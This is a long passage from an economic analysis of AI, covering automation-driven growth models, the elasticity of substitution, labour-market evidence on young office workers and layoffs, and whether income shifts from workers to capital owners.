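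Switching a task from a person to a machine brings almost no gain at first. If a clerk costs $25 an hour and the price of a machine that does the same work gradually falls to $24.99, the firm that switches saves one cent an hour. The gain comes later, as the machine gets better or cheaper faster than the clerk would have. In private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

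Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. For individual industries, they assumed no new automation after 1987 and found a loss of 57% in car making, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computer manufacturing. Balsinde's summary of their February seminar, *Past Automation and Future AI*, gives the loss as "around half" of past growth. On either figure, growth depended heavily on giving machines more kinds of work, because the tasks people still did would have limited the gains from better machines doing the same work.

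The weakest part of this calculation is ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledged in their January draft. If the true rate was half as high, the smallest advantage of machines consistent with the private business data would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method would no longer show that automation drove growth.

AI may also become cheap more abruptly than older machines did. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of AI models' output has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to an abstract reproduced in Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (2026). When a new model can suddenly do a task for a hundredth of a worker's wage, the firm saves 99% on the day it switches. The historical calculation assumes smooth switching and leaves out such jumps, so early gains from AI could be larger than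 past automation suggests.

### How late the explosion comes

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more of the work of producing goods and ideas, so growth speeds up. They simulate one case in which machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business since 1950, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Jones calls the second case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

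| Simulation | Output above the old trend in 2040 | In 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Past pace, January 2026 draft (σ = 0.5) | 4% | 19% |
| Past pace, March 2026 draft (σ = 0.3) | 3% | 13% |
| Past pace, Jones's slides of May 2026 | 4% | 15% |
| Computer-industry pace, March 2026 draft (σ = 0.3) | About 140% | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

If the past pace continues, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The two economists tried three assumptions about the last human tasks: machines eventually do everything, people always do 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The three paths look the same for about 75 years, so on this account nobody looking at economic data in 2060 could tell which was coming. After those 75 years, full automation leads to explosive growth, while the permanent 3% drags growth down to the rate at which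 people get better at their work, which the economists assume is 0.5% a year.

Whether growth explodes when the human share shrinks towards zero depends on a number they call Φ. It plays much the same part as r did in the argument about AI research, with 1 again as the threshold. Roughly,

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the starting growth rate of total output. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, Φ is just under 1, and growth does not explode, although it climbs very slowly to a high rate. With σ at 0.5, as in the January draft, Φ is about 1.3 and growth does explode. Jones and Tonetti estimated in their January slides that income would then become infinite after 178 years. So a modest change in σ reversed the long-run prediction while moving the forecast for 2040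 by a single percentage point. The near-term forecast is much sturdier than the verdict on whether AI eventually brings a discontinuity.

In the fast case, x is about 4% and Φ is about 2. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people remain essential somewhere. Even in this case, weak links delay the explosion for about forty years. In his May slides, Jones had growth reaching 13% by 2040.

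These simulations start around 2020, and the fast case has not matched actual growth so far. It implies growth of about 5% a year by now, roughly twice the latest growth in American output per hour. If the fast path began only in 2026, income would not become infinite until the mid-2060s.

Jones does not forecast the slow case. He told the San Francisco Fed that people would expect him to be a pessimist because he had spent his career on the graph of steady 2% growth, but that he found the case for acceleration persuasive over 25 years, if not over five. In his February slides, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect a mixture.

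### Whether past estimates of the elasticity still apply

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on two kinds of evidence. The first is a large literature on how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of many studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, because the estimates partly reflect firms handing whole tasks to machines, which they model separately.

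The second is the share of income that goes to computers. In private business, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are now everywhere. An elasticity below 1 implies a falling share for something that keeps getting cheaper. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* similarly notes that households spend many times more on housing, transport, health care or even restaurant meals than on computers and software.

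In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model relies on more than forty years of data from before modern AI. He notes that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that an economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. The last few years may have changed the quantities that the model treats as fixed. For example, he suspects that AI helps scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would make research more productive than the simulations allow.

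The objection is weaker for σ than for some of the other quantities. σ measures how well one task can substitute for another. In this model, a machine can completely replace a worker at any task it is able to do, so AI's ability to replace workers does not show that σ is high, though people sometimes argue that it does. Extra legal memos do not repair a roof, however well AI writes them. AI could quickly change x, the speed at which machines take over new tasks, and the historical data provide the least evidence about x.

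AI may not follow the same path as computers. Computers' share of income fell because their price dropped faster than people found new uses for them, and new uses for AI may come faster. Firms are spending more on AI even as its price falls, but spending on computers also rose in the 1990s before their share declined. Several more years of rising AI budgets would therefore not show whether AI's share will eventually fall too.

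### Getting around a bottleneck

A firm can respond to a bottleneck by redesigning the work to need less of the scarce task, as many have done in the past. Unit drive, for example, removed the need to repair overhead belts by getting rid of the belts. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks that have always been necessary, which seems to rule out such redesign. They reply that most inventions are new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version with entirely new products and found that many of its predictions were the same, though they leave a full treatment to later work.

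Their own formula suggests that redesign becomes more valuable as AI improves. In the earlier case with σ at 0.5, the tasks that AI cannot do earn 70% of income. If firms doubled the productivity of the people doing those tasks, total output would rise by 54% without AI. Once AI had made the other tasks unlimited, the same change would double total output, because nothing else would be limiting it.

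A worker with an AI assistant could produce the same effect without any redesign. Coey points out that the model treats machines and people as alternatives within each task, whereas people often use AI as a partner. Suppose an electrician rewiring an old building uses an AI that reads the plans and locates the faults, and she finishes in 20% less time. Her output per hour rises by 25%. A similar gain across all the tasks people still do would raise total output by 25% once the other tasks were unlimited. That is more than the 17% gain from making those other tasks, which are 30% of the total, unlimited under Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3.

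Coey mainly proposes that inventors will aim at the bottlenecks, because that is where the profit is, whereas the model spreads new ideas over all tasks in a fixed pattern. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper in which machines learn from data, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data when tasks are complements, and automation keeps advancing. The software company that turned to AI reviewers when code review became its bottleneck is a small real example.

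The reply is that inventors have always had this incentive to work on weak links, and it does not guarantee quick success. They automated 1.7% of tasks each year while trying hard to automate whatever was scarce and expensive. Self-driving cars, one of Jones's examples, have had rich backers and an enormous market since the American defence agency DARPA held its driverless-car race in 2005, but more than twenty years later they still serve only a small part of that market.

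### If AI and robots take over the weak links

The most direct challenge comes from Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor and accepts the model but disputes its dates. He argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's equations, in which full automation also leads to explosive growth. McCluskey expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

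Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to do for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class or negotiating a delicate business deal. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned between tasks. In his view, the effects have had too little time to show in data that end between 2017 and 2023. He relies partly on METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can handle keeps doubling, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern.

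His timetable requires an extraordinary break with the past. If people still do 19% of tasks, as Jones and Tonetti estimate for 2023, and machines keep taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people will still do about 14% in 2040. At the computer industry's pace of about 4% a year, people will do about 10%. To get close to zero by 2030, the human share would have to halve every year.

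Something like that has happened in one task, writing code at Google and Anthropic. Coey calls such systems digital workers, whose numbers firms can increase by investing. He suggests adding them to the model because they would relieve its main constraint, the slow growth of human labour. But programmers still review code and decide what to build, and the research agents in the CRUX test failed at judgement, not engineering. The evidence is thinner still for physical work, where robots can successfully fold laundry 99% of the time but are far from able to rewire a house.

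Even if capable robots existed in 2030, physical work would remain a bottleneck until factories had made enough of them. Suppose the physical work of a large country would take 100 million robots, and that factories make one million in 2030. The country would have enough by 2036 if production doubled every year, but not until 2043 if it grew 30% a year. McCluskey thinks the main obstacle is now fairly ordinary hardware engineering rather than software, so his forecast depends on how fast companies can expand the mining, chip making and assembly needed to build robots. He also expects limits such as energy to remain after people stop being the constraint. Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources, which AI cannot create.

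## What has happened to jobs

The weak links that hold back output also keep people employed, because a firm still needs people for whatever its machines cannot do. Economists call it displacement when a machine takes over a task that people used to do, and reinstatement when a technology creates new tasks for people, such as checking what an AI system has written. Both terms refer to tasks, not whole jobs. A firm could hand a fifth of every clerk's work to AI and still keep all its clerks if lower prices brought in enough extra customers.

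Employment can also fall without layoffs. Suppose an accounting firm has 20 bookkeepers, three of whom leave each year. If AI takes over part of the work and the firm replaces only one of the three each year, it has 14 bookkeepers after three years. Layoff counts would not include the six lost jobs. The people affected are applicants the firm would otherwise have hired, most of them young.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts that displacement and reinstatement will continue together for decades, so that the content of jobs changes much more than their number. People who expect full automation predict that displacement will eventually exceed reinstatement, because AI will learn the new tasks too. Someone who expects this around 2040 has no reason to expect high unemployment in 2026, so a calm labour market is evidence mainly against forecasts of upheaval within a few years. Both views are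 compatible with weak hiring in occupations where AI already performs well. They differ on whether the weakness will spread to experienced workers and other occupations, and whether people or machines will do the new tasks.

### Little change in the totals

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0% in November 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the number of jobs also fell, by 6,000, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. The unemployment rate could still fall because the labour force, meaning everyone working or looking for work, shrank by about 178,000. For example, if a town has a labour force of 1,000 and 41 of them have no job, the rate is 4.1%. If one of the 41 stops looking for work, the rate drops to 4.0%, although nobody has found a job.

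Over the past year the American labour force has shrunk by a million, to about 170 million. Even if that million still wanted jobs, unemployment would be only about 4.6%. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy is at or near full employment and cannot create many jobs because few people are left to hire. But hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and this fall in real pay does not fit his account well, because employers who are short of workers usually have to offer more.

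The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers:

| Effect of AI on the firm's employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These are probably percentages of the firms that use AI, since 5.4% reported a change in the first round, when only about 5% of all firms used AI. Two years later, far more firms used AI, but a slightly smaller share of them reported an effect on employment.

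The survey question has no comparison group, so each firm has to judge what would have happened without AI. An owner who would otherwise have hired a trainee may well answer "no change". The survey also does not record how many jobs each firm added or cut.

In the same survey, task displacement and reinstatement were roughly in balance. Of the firms using AI, 10% reported that it had taken over a task from an employee, and 11% that it had introduced a task nobody had done before. Among the firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of them rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. Even after that rise, firms reporting a large number made up only about one in 700 American firms.

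Workers report similar effects. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data. Like the firms, the workers could report only what had happened to them, so the survey could not count jobs that were never advertised.

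### The Danish pay records

Better evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everybody's pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, software developers, journalists and customer-support staff.

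The two economists used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT arrived for workers who used chatbots and for similar workers who did not. Suppose the users' average pay rose from 100 to 106 and the non-users' from 97 to 103. Both rose by six, so the estimated effect of chatbots would be zero, even though the users earned more throughout. The actual estimates were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch. That held even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large gains in productivity.

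Workers' tasks changed more than their pay. Of the workers who used chatbots, 85% put the time they saved into other tasks. About 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, and about 17% had done so where the employer promoted their use. These tasks included reviewing AI output and writing rules for using it, a clear example of reinstatement. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few people switched to change average earnings.

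Humlum and Vestergaard published this version in March 2026, but the pay records stop in December 2024, before most firms had AI agents. Comparing users with non-users also misses anything that affects both groups equally. If chatbots made advertising copy cheap, employers might pay all copywriters less, including those who had never used a chatbot. Pay would fall equally in both groups, and the comparison would still show no effect.

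### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, using the same ratings as Acemoglu.

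Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Workers in their thirties and forties show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

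The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners, as the accounting firm did, not because they pushed young workers out. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose a job, and the drop was at least as large in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

High interest rates, a pullback after overhiring in the pandemic, remote work and worse schooling during lockdowns could all have hurt the same young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table shows how much faster or slower employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

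| What the comparison allows for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| How much of the work people do remotely | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates changes almost nothing, but the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the rate rises of 2022 affected offices. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening as rates peaked, levelled off and then fell.

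Education matters far more. Controlling for it halves the gap, and controlling for all three factors leaves a gap that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so the jobs exposed to AI are nearly the same as the jobs done by graduates. If AI is good at exactly what universities teach, controlling for education also removes part of the effect of AI. If recent graduates struggle because they learned less in the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

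Overhiring explains only the early part of the decline in exposed occupations. During the pandemic, these occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and they have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, and were complete by about the time ChatGPT appeared. A correction for overhiring should have stopped there, but the decline continued. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the result.

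The way people use AI gives some support to the idea that it is responsible for the fall in young workers' employment. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users often hand over tasks, but showed no such pattern in occupations where they often collaborate. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaborative use. Interest rates would not obviously produce these differences.

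The gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment grew about 2 points more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of over 20 points, but differ for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms, so some of the young workers missing from its data may have found work at small ones.

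Other researchers are similarly divided. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, using American CVs and job advertisements, also find fewer people entering junior roles (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*). Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that early-career hiring dropped in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though part of the trend may have begun earlier. But Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI up to 2024, according to a June 2026 research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute much of the apparent effect of AI to remote work.

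In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut junior staff more than others had. If managers were replacing beginners with chatbots, those workplaces should have cut more, so something other than AI may explain the Danish decline. Firms may also have hired less because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it, or encouraging staff to use a chatbot in 2024 may have been too small a step to affect employment.

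Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve see evidence of some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Their reading seems better for office work, because two independent datasets agree, the decline has outlasted the pandemic correction, and it is deepest where AI replaces tasks. It is still unclear how much of the gap is due to AI.

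### Missing office jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate appears in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, its November 2026 report with the group RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the current total at about 31.9 million, instead of 33.4 million. The number of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass report finds that the shortfall comes from firms not hiring workers, rather than laying them off.

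The estimate is fragile because it compares white-collar employment with a trend line. Anything that slowed employment growth by just under 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019 would produce the whole shortfall of about 4.5%. A labour force that is no longer growing would be one such cause, and the researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring.

AI is also unlikely to have started the decline, because very few firms were using it when white-collar employment began to fall in 2023. *Rough time for office workers* (2026), published by the Burning Glass Institute in February, dated job losses in finance, information and professional services from late 2022 and listed overhiring and streamlining as explanations alongside automation. AI may have prolonged a fall that began for other reasons. The report gives more specific evidence for this. In industries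 that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the whole economy it had barely changed.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Ellison, writing for the news site Forkast, cites a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of 87,714 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first five months of 2026, or 22% of all the cuts announced in that period. That is about 17,500 a month. US employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month, so most layoffs are not in such tallies.

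The tally has no comparison group, and it depends on what executives choose to say. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the extra staff unnecessary. According to Big Technology, Jack Dorsey gave AI as a reason for laying off 40% of the staff at his payments company, Block. An outsider cannot tell how many of those people he would have laid off anyway. Till von Wachter, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) that the role of AI in recent layoffs has been "notoriously hard to pin down".

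Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. In Dixon's survey, 3% of workers blamed AI for the loss of a job since 2023, which would be nearly five million people nationwide. Even at the Challenger tally's pace for that whole period, companies would have cut only about 750,000 jobs. Workers often do not know why their employer let them go, so the survey figure is probably far too high, but the gap shows that neither workers' nor companies' accounts are a reliable measure of how many jobs have been lost to AI.

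Investment in AI has created some jobs. Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, when construction firms added 8,000. Such jobs depend on the investment boom, and laid-off office workers are unlikely to fill many of them.

### The firms that spend most on AI

In the autumn of 2026 the Financial Times reported that, among nearly 22,000 American companies, those investing most heavily in AI had increased their white-collar staff by 10.2%. *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?* (Solis, 2026) traces the figure to a study by Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. That study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), matched Ramp's payment records for 21,559 firms with Revelio's estimates of staff numbers, which are based on online professional profiles. The 10.2% is growth in total headcount, not only white-collar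 jobs, over the two years after a firm began paying for AI. Entry-level headcount grew by 12%.

The growth came entirely from the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, about $34 a month on average. The other two thirds spent less than $3 and had no significant change in headcount. Since $34 would have bought only a subscription or two per person, "heavy" investment here is modest by the standards of late 2026.

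Kharazian and colleagues found even larger gains when they compared adopters with firms that never bought AI, but they put less weight on that result because adopters had already been growing faster. In their main analysis, they compared each firm with others that went on to spend similar amounts but had not yet started. This comparison is better, but it assumes that the timing of a firm's first AI purchase is unrelated to its hiring plans. A start-up that has just raised money from investors may use it to hire people and buy AI tools in the same month. About a third of the adopters had venture-capital backing. Headcount at the heavy spenders also followed a different path from that at the comparison firms in three of the eleven months tested before adoption.

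The heavy spenders were small, with 27 employees on average, and the gains were concentrated in the information sector. At that size, growth of 10.2% would add fewer than three employees per firm, or about 4,500 jobs across all 1,664 heavy spenders. That is far too few to offset a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs or to disprove that such a shortfall exists.

The result does rule out the simple story in which a firm buys AI and then cuts its junior staff. The result is compatible with the ADP data, which come mostly from larger firms. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives by two Federal Reserve banks, likewise found larger expected job cuts at large firms, but a small effect on overall employment.

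Comparing firms with one another can also hide a fall in total jobs. Suppose two advertising agencies each employ 50 people. One adopts AI, wins clients from the other and grows to 55, while its rival shrinks to 42. The comparison would suggest that AI creates jobs, even though the two agencies' combined employment fell from 100 to 97. Neither the Danish study nor the Ramp study can detect this kind of loss. A large loss would show up in national job totals, but so far none has.

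### The radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because he thought it obvious that AI would overtake them. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, one of the most enthusiastic users of AI among American hospitals, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast.

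Hinton went wrong by treating one task as the whole job. Radiologists read scans, but they also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the findings with other doctors and are responsible for mistakes. Faster reading can even raise the demand for radiologists. Suppose ten radiologists read 1,000 scans a week, and AI lets each of them read 125 instead of 100. If quicker and cheaper results lead doctors to order 1,500 scans, the hospital needs twelve radiologists. Anyone who predicts the end of a profession because an AI system has passed its exam or matched its experts on one kind of problem is making the same mistake.

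However, the Mayo Clinic is a single hospital, and nobody knows how many radiologists it would have hired without AI. It may have grown for other reasons or attracted staff from elsewhere. The case is also weak evidence about more general systems. The hospital's 250 models are presumably narrow tools that each find certain things in certain images, while people do the rest of the work. If one system could choose the scan, read it, compare it with the patient's history and explain the result to the surgeon, the extra 500 scans in the example would need no extra radiologists.

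Somebody would still have to sign the report, so radiologists would probably stay employed for some years after a system could do the rest of their work. If a hospital needed fewer radiologists, it would probably train fewer long before it dismissed any, judging by what has happened to young office workers.

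## Whether income is moving from workers to owners of capital

A country can have nearly everyone employed while workers receive a shrinking share of what it produces. We therefore can't tell from employment figures alone who receives the gains from AI.

The division of income between workers and owners of capital is also the clearest test of whether AI breaks with economic history. Earlier machines raised wages because they needed workers. When firms buy more lorries, for example, they compete for drivers, and drivers' pay goes up. If lorries drove themselves, firms could add more without hiring anybody, so buying them would not push up drivers' pay. Labour should keep roughly its old share of income if AI stays a tool that people use, but that share should fall towards zero if AI can replace people at every kind of work. Only a large change would distinguish the two cases, because ordinary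 causes can also move the share by several percentage points.

### How the shares depend on the amount of capital

The standard formula treats AI systems and robots as capital and links the two shares to the amount of capital per worker:

capital's share / labour's share = c × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here c is a constant, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy, not between groups of tasks as in the weak-link formula. When capital per worker doubles, owners have twice as much capital, but each unit earns less relative to the wage. If σ is 0.5, each unit earns a quarter of what it did relative to the wage, so owners' income halves relative to workers' income. If σ is 2, each unit earns 71% of what it did, so owners' relative income rises by 41%.

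Suppose capital starts with a third of income and labour with two thirds, a ratio of 0.5, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the ratio becomes 0.5 × 10^0.5, or 1.58. Capital's share is then 1.58/2.58, or 61%. The table gives the result for other values of σ, along with the output and wages the same model implies.

| σ | Capital's share | Output per worker | Wage |
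|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.5 | 52% | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |

Wages rise in every row. At a σ of 2, workers earn about 70% more than before, but their share of income falls from 67% to 39%.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, were 0.5, owners would not build ten times as much capital, because each unit would earn 98% less than at the start. When capital and labour complement each other, falling returns limit how much capital profit-seeking owners accumulate.

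Some 2026 models treat AI as a separate input to production. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), for example, separates AI capital from ordinary machines. Better AI raises wages in this model unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds a threshold. Yango puts that threshold well above standard estimates of the elasticity, but those estimates mostly describe older machines.

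*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models "artificial labour", which does a worker's tasks but which its owner can buy and multiply like a machine. In the model, a job stays with a person as long as at least one of its core tasks still needs a human. Near full automation, workers' total earnings can shrink because few such jobs are left, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

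The average wage can rise while workers' total pay and share of income fall. Suppose an economy produces $7,500 and pays 100 workers $50 each, so labour's share is 67%. Output then doubles to $15,000, but only 40 jobs remain, each paying $75. The average wage has risen by half, but total pay has fallen from $5,000 to $3,000 and labour's share has fallen to 20%.

Pay is not guaranteed to rise either. If a machine can do a person's whole job for $5 an hour, and firms can buy as many such machines as they like, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $5 an hour for the same work.

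### The argument of *Capital in the 22nd Century*

In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Philip Trammell is an economist, and his co-author is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Their argument has five steps:

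1. People own capital much more unequally than they earn income.
2. The rich save more and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster than other people's.
3. Until now, growth in capital has limited the resulting inequality, because it lowered returns and raised wages.
4. Once AI and robots can do all work, growth in capital will no longer have this effect, and capital's share of income will rise towards 100%.
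5. Nearly everything will then eventually belong to those who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily and worldwide.

They take no position on when full automation will arrive.

In the United States, wealth is distributed more unequally than income. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

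Trammell and Patel expect worse than 0.75, because rich and poor households own different assets. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. Company shares would gain a great deal, and their ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. Private companies, in which small investors usually cannot buy shares, have also grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could make it easier to pool small savings to invest in such companies, but doubt this would close the gap in returns.

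For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing machines and methods that made their plentiful workers more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, poor countries would lose this way of catching up, and each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

### Whether capital can replace labour, and how far

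Trammell and Patel compare capital in the past to water in a desert. A few families who own all the wells can charge a lot for water, but if they keep digging, the price eventually falls faster than the supply grows and they earn less in total. As evidence, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that if it did, capital could have kept multiplying without more workers, and each new invention would have permanently raised the growth rate. Growth in the leading economies has instead been roughly steady for centuries.

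Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also notes that most estimates of σ are well below 1. This doesn't contradict Trammell and Patel, who cite the same estimates to argue against Piketty but predict that AI will push σ above 1.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and a bundle of skilled labour and equipment is about 0.89. At that value, AI and skilled workers are mild complements, and each doubling of AI capital relative to the bundle cuts the income from AI capital by about 8% relative to the income from the bundle.

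This is evidence against the claim that AI already replaces skilled workers across the economy, but weak evidence about the future. The study's AI capital is mainly specialised chips, measured up to 2024, before agents were widely used. AI's weight in production was only about 2.4%, so a modest error could move the estimate to the other side of 1.

Albrecht's more important objection is that capital's share can keep rising without reaching 100%. Labour's share disappears only if machines become perfect substitutes for people, so that people have no comparative advantage in anything, or if capital grows without limit. Capital grows without limit only if a new machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward the saver for waiting.

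Suppose that σ has risen to 2 and that a new machine earns 15% of its price a year. Investors need 8%, of which 5% covers wear and 3% compensates them for waiting. In the formula's model, the return falls as capital accumulates and reaches 8% when capital per worker has grown about elevenfold. Investment then only replaces what wears out, and capital's share stops at about 62%. If the return had started at 30%, it would never fall below 10%, so investors would keep adding capital and its share would approach 100%. Whether labour's share settles at a lower level or falls towards zero can therefore depend on the profitability of the machines as well as on σ.

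Albrecht thinks fast progress makes the higher outcome unlikely. A chip loses value mainly because next year's chip is better, and he estimates cutting-edge AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year. Investors would then need a 33% return every year indefinitely.

But the progress that makes old chips lose value also makes new ones cheaper. Luduvice and Pinheiro find that the price of AI hardware, adjusted for quality, fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. An owner whose chips lose 27% of their value can replace the same computing power for 27% less. Obsolescence therefore slows the growth of owners' wealth much more than the growth of computing capacity, which is what workers compete with. Shortages of land, energy or minerals would limit that capacity more firmly.

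### Whether people will keep paying for human work

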